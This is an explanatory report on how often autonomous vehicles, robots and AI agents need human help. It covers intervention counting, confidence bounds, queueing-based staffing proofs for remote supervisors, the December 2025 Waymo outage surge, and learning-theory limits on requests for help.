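# Provable guarantees versus empirical estimates of how often autonomous systems need human help

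## What does it mean for an autonomous system to need human help?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Self-driving taxis, delivery robots and AI software agents (programs that take actions on a user's behalf, such as running code and sending messages) are examples, and all of them still need human help at times. A self-driving taxi may stop at a road closure it cannot interpret until a worker in an office suggests a way round. A coding agent may pause until a programmer tells it which of two designs to build. Human oversight means people watching such a system, approving its actions or standing by to correct it while it works. An intervention is any occasion when a person takes over, corrects or advises the system, whether the person or the system initiated it.

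How often an autonomous system needs human help largely determines how many people must stand by. Mathematical proofs can establish an upper limit on this frequency, and records of systems in use can provide an estimate of it. Both the limit and the estimate depend on what counts as help, and companies, regulators and researchers count different things.

### The forms of help

A safety driver sits in the vehicle, watches it and can take control at once. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the state's testing rules, requires this person to monitor the road and the automated system. California's former rules required companies to report disengagements, which are switches out of autonomous mode during testing because of a technology failure or a safety concern. Safety drivers sometimes back up other humans. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning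 from Disengagements*, studied 25 people learning to drive cars remotely for the company Vay in Las Vegas. Over 14,292 km, safety drivers in the cars overrode them 183 times because of the learners' own errors.

Remote assistance is advice or confirmation sent from a distance to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. At Waymo, the American robotaxi company, remote agents answer requests but do not watch the cars continuously, and the car's software can use or reject their answers, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, works similarly. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that if a truck's request went unanswered, it would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

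In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes the vehicle directly. Tesla allows this as a last resort; according to its letter to Markey, staff may take over only at 2 mph or less and drive at no more than 10 mph. The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance is less clear than the names suggest. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, and it counts a distant person as driving if they are watching the road ready to make one, even if they never touch the controls.

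Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, waits by default for the user to approve each action. Users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it works. The agent can also stop to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Routine approvals are better treated as oversight than as interventions, because if every action needs approval, the intervention rate is one per action however well the agent performs.

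Any such rate applies only within the system's "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, weather and tasks for which a company or regulator has approved it. Vay's learners drove in daylight, on streets with limits up to 35 mph, with a stable data connection and no rain, snow or ice. Their 183 interventions are therefore poor evidence of how often intervention would be needed on a motorway on a wet night.

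### Requests, help, need and harm

"How often does it need help?" can mean how often the system requests help, how often a person gives it, how often the system could not have continued safely (or at all) without it, or how often harm follows. Any of these events can occur without the others.

Requests can far outnumber needs. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars contact remote staff in ambiguous situations even when the software can confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A system may also need help without requesting it, because it fails to recognise that it is in trouble. If nobody steps in, this is a missed need.

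Help can also be wrong. In January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software asked remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In a log that recorded only the request, the answer and any harm, the event would look like a success, even though the car was right to be stopped until it received the answer.

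Harm can occur without a prior request for help. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a student, who reported minor injuries. In the NTSB's account, the remote agent acted after the collision, calling 911 and then giving directions for moving the car to the kerb. Waymo does not design its requests to help avoid collisions in real time, so its request rate is a weak guide to this kind of harm.

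If ten delivery robots each work 100 hours, the fleet has 1,000 hours of exposure, which is the amount of operation over which we count events.

| What happens | Requests | Help given | Help needed | Harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robot sends a request, then solves the problem itself | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person answers; robot would have managed anyway | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Person answers; robot could not have managed | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
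| Nobody answers; robot stays stuck | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person steps in unasked, rightly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person steps in unasked, needlessly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed need | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **40** | **16** | **13** | **2** |

Only one answered request for help led to harm, when a robot followed bad advice and knocked over a bicycle. In the other harmful incident, a robot scraped a parked car because its need for help went unnoticed.

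The operator's computers record the first two columns automatically. Someone has to fill in the third by judging what the robot would have done alone, and two of the three missed needs left no trace. If the operator told staff to stop watching the cameras and only answer requests, the two unasked interventions would disappear and help given would fall from 16 to 14. The same 13 needs would remain, with four missed instead of three, even though the drop in help given would make the robots look more independent.

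The distinction between requesting help and needing it matters in a current dispute. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material because its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection to using requests as a measure of need, since requests are three times as common as cases of real need in the invented fleet. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. That share is much closer to a measure of need, and Waymo gave no figure for it either.

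### Why the frequency matters

The driver can account for more than half of a conventional taxi's total cost, according to International Energy Agency findings reported in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). Employing one supervisor per robotaxi would add back most of that wage, on top of the cost of the extra hardware and the control centre, so the saving comes from sharing staff across vehicles. Salvador also describes a model by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston in which robotaxis cut frontline taxi jobs by 57% to 76%, depending on the assumed staffing ratios.

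Operators now have far fewer remote workers than vehicles. The Chinese company Pony.ai went from 20 to 30 vehicles per remote safety worker, according to Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026). In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, though the cars are not all on the road at once. Mileage is a cleaner measure. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty.

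If each of the invented fleet's 16 interventions takes five minutes, and the ten robots work the same 100 hours, a single helper is busy for 80 minutes in total and idle for almost 99% of the time. Based on workload alone, one person could serve hundreds of robots, but the practical number may be lower because several robots sometimes request help at once.

In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a concentrated spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo paused the service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie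 Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, and a commentary at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that freeing them may require moving particular cars first. Assistance that deals with each car separately is badly suited to that.

### Guarantees and estimates

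A guarantee sets an upper limit on how often a system will need help, if its assumptions hold. An estimate is based on counting the times a system needed help over a known amount of operation, and gives a range that the rate probably lies in.

Suppose the delivery robots' software can send a request only at a street crossing, and only once per crossing, and that no route has more than six crossings. Then no trip can produce more than six requests. This guarantee is a worst-case bound, a proved limit that holds in every case the stated assumptions allow. It needs no operating records, and it holds during a power cut as well as on an ordinary day. But it may be far higher than the usual number of requests, and it no longer holds if someone adds a route with eight crossings. It also limits only requests, so a robot that never recognises trouble still satisfies it.

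*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) applies worst-case reasoning to an automated car joining a highway. A remote human takes control if the car and a human-driven vehicle already on the highway could both reach the merge point within a few seconds by accelerating as hard as possible. If the assumed maximum accelerations are right, neither vehicle can arrive sooner than calculated. The resulting bounds are on how much supervision the cars need, and crashes remain possible because the human who takes over can still make a mistake.

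An estimate starts from counts, and it needs a model of how events arrive. The usual one is a Poisson process: events happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If the rate is $\lambda$ per hour and the exposure is $T$ hours, the expected count is $\lambda T$, and the probability of seeing exactly $n$ events is

$$P(n)=\frac{(\lambda T)^n e^{-\lambda T}}{n!}.$$

At 16 interventions per 1,000 hours, a robot averages 1.6 interventions in 100 hours of work. Its chance of having none is $e^{-1.6}$, or about 20%, so around two of the ten robots would need no interventions by luck alone.

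The same model can be used in reverse to compute a confidence bound from a count. A confidence bound is a lower or upper limit on the true rate, computed by a method that is right in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Together, the two limits form a range. For the fleet's 16 interventions, the standard 95% range is 9.1 to 26.0 per 1,000 hours. For its two harms, the range is 0.24 to 7.2 per 1,000 hours, so the upper limit is about thirty times the lower limit. The 95% describes the method over many repetitions, so any single range either contains the true rate or misses it.

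The method gives a range of 11.0 to 14.8 interventions per 1,000 km for the 183 interventions in Las Vegas. Hans and Adamy found that the rate dropped steeply over a learner's first 400 km and then levelled off, so the range describes an average over beginners and more practised drivers. It would be too low for a beginner and probably too high for someone with 600 km of experience.

An estimate has assumptions too, even if they are easier to overlook than those of a proof. A worst-case bound with a sound proof fails only when an assumption is false. A confidence bound can also fail by chance, and using one to plan next year's staffing assumes that next year will resemble the recorded period. During the San Francisco power cut, a single cause set off many requests at once, which violated the Poisson assumptions that requests are independent and arrive at a steady rate.

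## How can one prove how many human supervisors a fleet needs?

To prove a staffing level, one has to link events on the road to the number of people in a control room. Hickert and colleagues do this for automated cars joining a highway. They define a rule for when a car calls a remote supervisor, who then drives it until the merge is complete. They bound how often traffic will trigger the rule, then use a formula from telephone engineering to convert the rate of calls into a number of supervisors. The rule relies on little more than a limit on how fast vehicles can accelerate. The staffing formula is also valid only if calls arrive independently.

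### When a car calls a supervisor

A vehicle travelling at speed $v$, with a maximum acceleration of $a_{\max}$, can cover at most

$$d = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}t^2$$

in the next $t$ seconds. The road ahead of it, up to that distance, is its reachable zone. A merging car calls a supervisor when the merge point lies inside its own zone and also inside the zone of at least one vehicle on the highway.

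With a horizon of five seconds and a maximum acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, a highway vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) can cover 169 metres, and a car on the ramp travelling at 20 metres per second can cover 119 metres. If they are 160 and 110 metres from the merge point, the car calls a supervisor. If the highway vehicle is instead 200 metres away, the car merges without a supervisor, because the other vehicle cannot reach the merge point within five seconds.

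The horizon must be long enough for a person to take over. Hickert and colleagues use five to eight seconds, based on an experiment in which people needed that long to take control of a car safely. A longer horizon means more calls, since the same highway vehicle can cover 288 metres in eight seconds.

The rule errs on the side of calling, so it triggers a call even if one vehicle would pass the merge point several seconds before the other. It also stays valid if vehicles change lanes, because moving sideways can only shorten the distance a vehicle covers along the road.

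However, the paper takes its maximum acceleration from a standard model of ordinary driving. Someone who accelerates at 4 metres per second squared covers 200 metres in five seconds. A merging car that assumed a maximum of 1.5 would overlook that driver 190 metres away. The rule also ignores vehicles that have already passed the merge point, so if one of them stops suddenly, the merging car has to brake without help.

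### How often traffic triggers the rule

Hickert and colleagues model the highway as a single-lane ring of length $c$, with ramps leading on and off. A vehicle that is equally likely to be anywhere on the ring can reach a given merge point with probability $d_i/c$, where $d_i$ is the length of its reachable zone. The probability that at least one of $R$ vehicles can reach it is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

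$$P(\text{at least one vehicle can reach the merge point}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{d_i}{c}.$$

Mathematicians call this the union bound. It holds even if the vehicles bunch together, because overlapping zones can only make the true probability smaller than the sum.

If there are four vehicles on the ring and each covers a tenth of it, the bound is 40%. The paper assumes the same probability in its charts for automated cars that cannot communicate with one another. But its tables use 16 vehicles, and it derives the figure of a tenth from the spacing of ramps on interstate highways in Washington and California. With 16 vehicles, the bound is 160%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

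A cleverer proof would not help without further assumptions. If the 16 vehicles are evenly spaced, they are a sixteenth of the ring apart. Each covers a tenth of the ring, so at least one can always reach the merge point, and every merging car has to call a supervisor. If their positions are independent instead, the probability that none can reach the merge point is $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%, so about 81% of merges need a supervisor.

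The bound also describes a single moment. A car may find the highway clear when it can first reach the merge point, but still need a supervisor two seconds later because another vehicle has come within range. The share of merges that lead to a call can therefore be higher than the probability in the formula.

### From calls to supervisors

Let $\lambda$ be the total number of calls per hour from all the ramps, and let $\mu$ be the number of merges that one supervisor can handle per hour. The load, $a=\lambda/\mu$, is the average number of supervisors who would be busy if there were always enough of them. If all $k$ supervisors are busy when a call arrives, the car merges unsupervised, because the merge is only seconds away and the call cannot wait.

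Suppose that calls follow a Poisson process, and let $\pi_i$ be the share of time during which exactly $i$ supervisors are busy. The number of busy supervisors rises from $i$ to $i+1$ when a call arrives, which happens $\lambda\pi_i$ times an hour on average. It falls from $i+1$ to $i$ when one of them finishes, which happens $(i+1)\mu\pi_{i+1}$ times an hour. Over a long period the rises and falls must balance:

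$$\lambda\pi_i=(i+1)\mu\pi_{i+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_{i+1}=\frac{a}{i+1}\,\pi_i.$$

Starting from $\pi_0$ and applying this repeatedly gives $\pi_i=(a^i/i!)\,\pi_0$. The shares must add up to 1, which fixes $\pi_0$. The share of time during which all $k$ supervisors are busy is then

$$P_k=\frac{a^k/k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k}a^i/i!}.$$

Poisson calls arrive independently of how busy the team is, so $P_k$ is also the share of calls that arrive when everyone is busy. Telephone engineers call the formula for $P_k$ Erlang's loss formula, after the Danish mathematician who used it to decide how many lines an exchange needed.

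Suppose a region produces 1,200 calls an hour and each takes 30 seconds. One supervisor can handle 120 an hour, so the load equals the full capacity of 10 supervisors. Ten supervisors would still leave 21% of calls unanswered, because calls cluster by chance. Fifteen would leave 3.6% unanswered, and 21 would leave about 0.09%, or roughly one call an hour. Leaving fewer than one call in a million unanswered would take 29 supervisors.

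The paper adds the condition $\lambda<\mu$, which would mean that a single supervisor could keep up with all the calls, but the formula does not need it. When calls wait in line, the load must be smaller than the number of staff or the line keeps growing, according to lecture notes from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. When the system turns calls away, no line forms, and the balance above holds at any load. Requiring $\lambda<\mu$ would also rule out the paper's own charts. With 10,000 merging vehicles an hour, a quarter of them automated and a 40% chance of a call, there are 1,000 calls an hour, while one supervisor who takes 30 seconds per merge can handle 120.

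The derivation assumes that a supervisor's chance of finishing in the next second is the same however long the merge has already lasted. Service times then follow an exponential distribution, in which very short times are the most common. Hickert and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic for merges, but it doesn't affect the result, because the share of time during which every supervisor is busy depends on service times only through their average. *Insensitivity in queueing systems* (Burman, 2016) describes this property as well known. If every merge took exactly 30 seconds, 21 supervisors would still miss 0.09% of calls.

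The formula is therefore more robust than the paper suggests, but the 0.09% is a long-run average under a probability model, and some hours will be worse even if the model is right. The rule for calling, by contrast, covers every movement that the assumed accelerations allow.

### How cooperating cars reduce the load

A human-driven vehicle has a large reachable zone because nobody knows what the driver will do next. An automated car on the highway can transmit its planned path, so the merging car only has to allow for where that car will be. This shrinks the automated car's zone in the proof from well over 100 metres to the length of the car plus any safety margin. If the automated car also slows down or speeds up to open a gap, the sum includes only human-driven vehicles.

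If five of the 16 vehicles cooperate in this way, the union bound falls from 1.6 to 1.1, which is still uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. At least seven must cooperate before the bound falls below 1.

That bound allows for the worst arrangement, in which every human-driven vehicle is closer to the merge point than any cooperating car. In ordinary mixed traffic on a single lane, a cooperating car that slows down also holds back everyone behind it. The paper's Theorem 2 works out the benefit for vehicles spread independently and evenly around the ring. If each vehicle covers a share $d$ of the ring and $S$ of the vehicles cooperate, the result is

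$$\frac{1-(1-d)^{S+1}}{S+1}.$$

With $d=0.1$ and $S=5$, this gives 7.8%, compared with 10% without cooperation. The theorem presents the expression as an upper limit on the probability that any vehicle on the highway can reach the merge point, but its proof covers only one human-driven vehicle. A later equation in the paper correctly adds up one such term for each human-driven vehicle. With 11 of them, the sum is 86%.

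The exact probability is also easy to find if all 16 positions are independent. A merging car has to call when the vehicle nearest the merge point is within reach and has a human driver. The nearest vehicle has an 81% chance of being within reach and an 11 in 16 chance of being human-driven, so the probability of a call is 56%. A reader who took 7.8% as the limit for the whole highway would expect about a seventh of the true number of calls. If the five automated cars shared their plans but did not make room, the probability would be about 69%, ignoring the length of the cars.

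The same reasoning shows why supervision is hardest when traffic is evenly mixed between automated and human-driven cars. As the automated share rises, more merging cars may need to call a supervisor, but fewer vehicles on the highway are unpredictable. In this simple model, the number of calls is proportional to the automated share times the human-driven share, which is highest when each is half. Hickert and colleagues' charts also show that a roughly even mix is the most difficult case.

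A modest cut in the load can greatly reduce missed calls. With 21 supervisors, lowering the load from 10 to 7 reduces the share of missed calls from 0.09% to 0.001%. This effect accounts for the improvements of several orders of magnitude reported in the paper. In one of its charts, with 30% of vehicles automated, a team covers 99.9999% of calls with cooperation and just over 90% without it.

Some of the improvement depends on an assumption about human drivers. Five cooperating cars reduce each human-driven vehicle's contribution by 22% if vehicles are evenly spread, but by 44% if human drivers tend to bunch up behind the cooperating cars. The bunched pattern was chosen because it seemed plausible and was not measured on a road.

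### A simulated day in Southern California

Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, replaced the ring with real highway networks. Their simulation framework, DISCES, covers interstates in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties, with 1,097 merge points. They used counts from road sensors to reconstruct the traffic of Wednesday 1 August 2018, then simulated each vehicle second by second, in separate runs with 25%, 50% and 75% of the vehicles automated.

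The rule for calling stayed the same, with a five-second horizon. The simulation applied it every second, so it also caught conflicts that developed as the car approached. The staffing figure for each run is the largest number of cars that needed a supervisor at the same moment during the day. These are the peaks when half of all vehicles were automated:

| Who gets a supervisor | Los Angeles | Orange | San Bernardino |
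|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every automated car, all the time | 10,181 | 6,785 | 6,813 |
| Every merging automated car | 60 | 75 | 77 |
| Merging cars with a possible conflict | 48 | 45 | 35 |
| The same, if automated cars share plans | 41 | 37 | 27 |
| The same, if they also make room | 36 | 30 | 33 |

In the simulation, Los Angeles needed 48 supervisors without cooperation and 36 with it, a reduction of more than 99% from one per car. Nearly all of this reduction comes from having supervisors watch only the cars that are merging, which lowers the number from 10,181 to 60. The reachable zones lower it to 48, and sharing plans and making room lower it to 36. The simulation assumes, but does not show, that the cars are safe between merges.

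The original merging paper makes a similar rough calculation. A 15-mile highway trip at 50 mph takes 18 minutes. If each trip has one merge and a supervised merge takes one minute, one supervisor could in theory serve 18 cars, even without reachable zones or cooperation.

Merging is only one reason a car may need help. Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average, according to press reporting cited by Hickert and colleagues. If each of the 10,181 automated cars on the road at the Los Angeles peak needed one minute of help per hour for reasons other than merging, this would keep about 170 supervisors busy, more than three times the number needed for merges.

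In San Bernardino, cars that only shared their plans needed 27 supervisors, while cars that also made room needed 33. The authors suggest that cooperation may be less useful on emptier roads. Cars that made room still had the lowest peak, or tied for it, in seven of the nine combinations of county and automated share. Average traffic speed fell by about 3% at most.

The peaks were also far above the averages. In Los Angeles without cooperation, an average of 16.2 supervisors were busy over the day, but the peak was 48. Under a Poisson process with a constant rate, an average load of 16.2 would almost never produce 48 simultaneous calls, so the call rate must have varied with the traffic. A company that staffed for the daily average would be badly short of supervisors in the afternoon.

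Hickert and colleagues therefore put the rate from each run's busiest hour into the loss formula to estimate long-term reliability. With the number of supervisors held fixed, they found that cooperation reduced missed calls by an average of 3.67 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 4,000. This reduction is much less certain than the headcounts. An average of 16.2 busy supervisors amounts to 1.4 million seconds of supervision in a day. If merges took about five seconds each, that would be about 280,000 merges, too few to check a failure rate of one in a million. The paper also defines its estimate of $\mu$ as the average time per merge, whereas the formula needs the inverse. This may be only a slip in notation, but if the calculations followed the definition, the reliability figures are wrong. The peaks in the table are unaffected either way.

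The study also found that one team for all three counties needs fewer people than three separate teams, and that the saving grows as the reliability target rises. Under the loss formula, two regions that each have a load of 10 need 21 supervisors each, or 42 in total, to keep missed calls to about 0.09%. A joint team needs only 35, because a busy spell in one region usually coincides with a quieter one in the other.

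None of these headcounts accounts for breaks, time between tasks or mistakes. If supervisors made a serious error in one merge out of 200, a team of 21 would mishandle about 0.5% of the risky merges and leave 0.09% unsupervised. Hiring more people to reduce the unsupervised share would barely change the total. Errors of this kind are plausible, given how often safety drivers had to override the learners at Vay.

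### When many cars need help at once

The loss formula's result is very sensitive to a surge in load. If the load doubles from 10 to 20, the same 21 supervisors miss about 13% of calls, and missed calls rise from about one an hour to 315 an hour.

| Supervisors | Calls missed at a load of 10 | Calls missed at a load of 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 3.6% | 33% |
| 21 | 0.09% | 13% |
| 25 | 0.003% | 5.0% |
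| 35 | less than 0.0001% | 0.07% |

A manager who saw the surge coming could call in 14 more people. But a proof based on the average load hides the surge and can underestimate how many calls are missed. In *Capacity sizing under parameter uncertainty*, Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi study staffing when the average arrival rate is uncertain, for example because of forecasting errors. Suppose that the load is 10 in 99 hours out of 100 and 20 in the remaining hour. The average load is 10.1, for which the formula predicts that 21 supervisors will miss 0.10% of calls. They would actually miss 0.35%, with three quarters of the missed calls in the busy hour.

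Calls that arrive together are harder to staff for, even if the hourly total does not change. If the 1,200 calls came in 60 batches of 20, with unlimited staff and exponential service times, an average of 10 supervisors would still be busy, but the standard deviation would rise from 3.2 to 10.2. If 50 cars call at the same moment, a team of 21 must leave at least 29 of them unanswered. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies remote centres that receive requests in large batches, and finds that staffing has to grow in proportion to batch size. In its model, batches arise because the software asks many workers to judge different possible futures for one car. A power cut can also create a batch by confusing many cars at once.

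The San Francisco outage of 20 December 2025 caused a surge of this kind. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

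The cars logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo cautions that these figures include stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, so they are not a count of unanswered requests. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a city hearing in March 2026, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

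Waymo's cars wait for an answer, whereas the merging cars cannot, so the right model is a queue with waiting. If $B$ is the share of calls that the loss formula gives for $k$ staff and a load of $a$, the share that has to wait is

$$C=\frac{kB}{k-a(1-B)},$$

provided that $a$ is less than $k$. With 21 staff and a load of 10, only 0.17% of calls wait, for about three seconds on average. At a load of 20, 76% wait, for about 30 seconds on average. At a load of 25, calls arrive faster than the staff can answer them. The team can handle 2,520 calls an hour but receives 3,000, so the backlog grows by 480 an hour. After one hour, a new caller waits more than 11 minutes.

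A queue like this can absorb a rising load for hours with little visible effect, then fail quickly once the load exceeds its capacity. The timeline in San Francisco fits that pattern, but Waymo has not published the number of requests or agents on duty that evening, so outsiders cannot confirm this. At the March hearing, the company declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. If it had about 70 agents on duty across all its cities, as it did in February, there would have been more requests than agents if one in ten of the 829 cars, or 83, had needed help at the same time.

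Waiting cars can also create more work by adding to congestion, which puts other cars in confusing situations and may make each request take longer to resolve. Changes in both $\lambda$ and $\mu$ then increase the load, and the requests are no longer independent even after the initial shock.

The surge also affected Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency workers once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. A staffing proof that treated the telephone line as an independent backup would therefore have been wrong.

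Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and said they had worked during smaller outages. A rule that is harmless with a few dozen cars can overwhelm the staff when hundreds of cars follow it at once. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. These changes reduce the load on the existing staff, as cooperation does in the merging proof.

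They deal with one shared cause, and others have followed. Dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November the company again paused service in the city when a storm flooded streets and several cars got stuck (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Neither report says that remote staff were overloaded, but with three such events in one city within a year, a staffing plan should treat them as a normal part of operation.

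Before the San Francisco power outage, Goodall warned of much larger surges in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024). If vehicles needed one five-minute request per 397 hours of driving, about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any given moment, and the country's operators could not help them all if an emergency made every one need a remote driver at once. After the outage, Philip Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly.

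The loss formula cannot prove this, because an earthquake would violate its assumptions. A bound that holds even when one event affects many cars has to limit how many can need a person at once. For merges, a fleet could enforce such a limit by having each car reserve a supervisor before it enters the ramp. Merges could then never outnumber supervisors, and a surge would cause delays instead of unsupervised merges. A car already on the street when the traffic lights go out cannot postpone its need for help. It has to be able to wait where it does no harm until a person is free, but some of Waymo's cars waited at the intersections instead.

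## Can a learning system be guaranteed to ask for help only rarely?

The merging cars in Hickert and colleagues' proof follow a fixed rule, so experience does not reduce how often they call a supervisor in the same traffic. A system that learns from the answers it gets should need less help over time. Computer scientists have proved upper limits on how many requests such a learner makes. Some of these limits are very high, because a learner that is never allowed to be wrong has to ask whenever it cannot rule out a mistake.

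### The price of never being wrong

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied a learner that receives one case at a time and must either answer correctly or say "I don't know", after which it is told the right answer. A single wrong answer makes the run a failure. They prove limits on how often the learner can say "I don't know", even if an adversary chooses the cases. The main assumption is that the true rule belongs to a known set of candidates.

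Suppose a delivery robot has to learn the highest kerb it can climb, and there are 1,024 candidate heights, from 0 to 102.3 millimetres in steps of 0.1 millimetres. The robot keeps the candidates that fit every answer so far. If the kerb ahead is climbable under all of them or under none, it acts. Otherwise it asks for help, and the answer eliminates at least one candidate. After at most 1,023 requests, a single candidate remains and the robot never asks again.

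The robot may need all 1,023 requests if the kerbs arrive from tallest to shortest and each one is too high, because every answer then eliminates only one candidate. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum note in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that no method that is never wrong can do better on rules of this kind. But if every height were equally likely at each kerb and the true limit were near the middle, the same robot would make about 14 requests on average, however long it worked.

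A robot that is allowed to make mistakes can follow the majority of the remaining candidates and never ask for help. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the robot makes at most 10 mistakes. This limit assumes that the robot always learns the right answer afterwards, which is doubtful here, since a robot that wrongly avoids a kerb never discovers that it could have climbed it.

Allowing one mistake avoids most of the requests. Sayedi and colleagues' robot would ask only when the smaller group of candidates has at least 32 members, and otherwise follow the majority. Each request then eliminates at least 32 candidates, and a mistake leaves fewer than 32, which the robot can narrow down without another mistake. The robot therefore makes at most 64 requests. Adjusting the threshold along the way lowers this limit to about 45, and allowing four mistakes lowers it to 20.

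Whether a system should accept some mistakes in order to ask for help less often depends on how serious the mistakes are. If exactly one of 1,024 doorways opens onto a staircase, a robot that assumes every doorway is safe never asks for help and makes only one mistake, but that mistake makes it fall down the stairs. A robot that never makes a mistake may have to ask about as many as 1,023 doorways.

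The gap between mistakes and requests can be much wider. Suppose an action is safe only when certain conditions from a list of 40 are all met, and the learner doesn't know which ones matter. It can learn the rule with 41 mistakes, but if it must avoid mistakes, it may need about a million requests for help. Unreliable answers also increase the number of requests. By Li and colleagues' formula, estimating one probability to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 738 yes-or-no observations.

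*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) considers streams of cases into which an adversary has inserted corrupted ones. It proves that some adversary can force any learner into many wrong answers or many needless abstentions, with at least on the order of a thousand of one or the other over a million cases.

If the true rule is not among the candidates, the kerb robot would still stop asking after at most 1,023 requests, but it would then go on making mistakes. A falling request rate is therefore no evidence that the robot has learned the right rule.

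### Deferring to a mentor

A robot's actions also change what happens next, and some cannot be undone. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent for this setting. It can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human expert.

The agent starts with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each, which it updates with experience. It keeps the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold $\beta$, say 95%, and picks the plan with the highest worst-case value across them. It defers to the mentor if its estimate of how well the mentor would do exceeds that worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

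Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero over time, and that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. They also limit the chance that the agent ever causes something that has never happened before. For a given event, that chance is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the probability the agent gave the true world at the start. The constant $c$ compares this with the starting probability of a second world, identical to the true one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. While the second world is among those the agent keeps, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, which is the main attraction of the method.

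But the formula requires extreme pessimism. If $w$ is one in a million and $c$ is a tenth, limiting the chance to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.999999999. With a $\beta$ of 0.95, the formula gives a limit far above 1, which guarantees nothing. The paper suggests that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise $w$ considerably.

The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's way of acting are both on the agent's lists, and that the true rewards never drop to zero. The agent would also need far more computing power than anyone has, except in very simple settings. For staffing, the biggest gap is that the result sets no deadline for requests to become rare. The agent could ask for help at every step for the first ten years, even if the probability of a request eventually approaches zero. The result also doesn't limit the total number of requests. If the chance of a request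 at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the agent would make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps, and the total would keep rising without limit.

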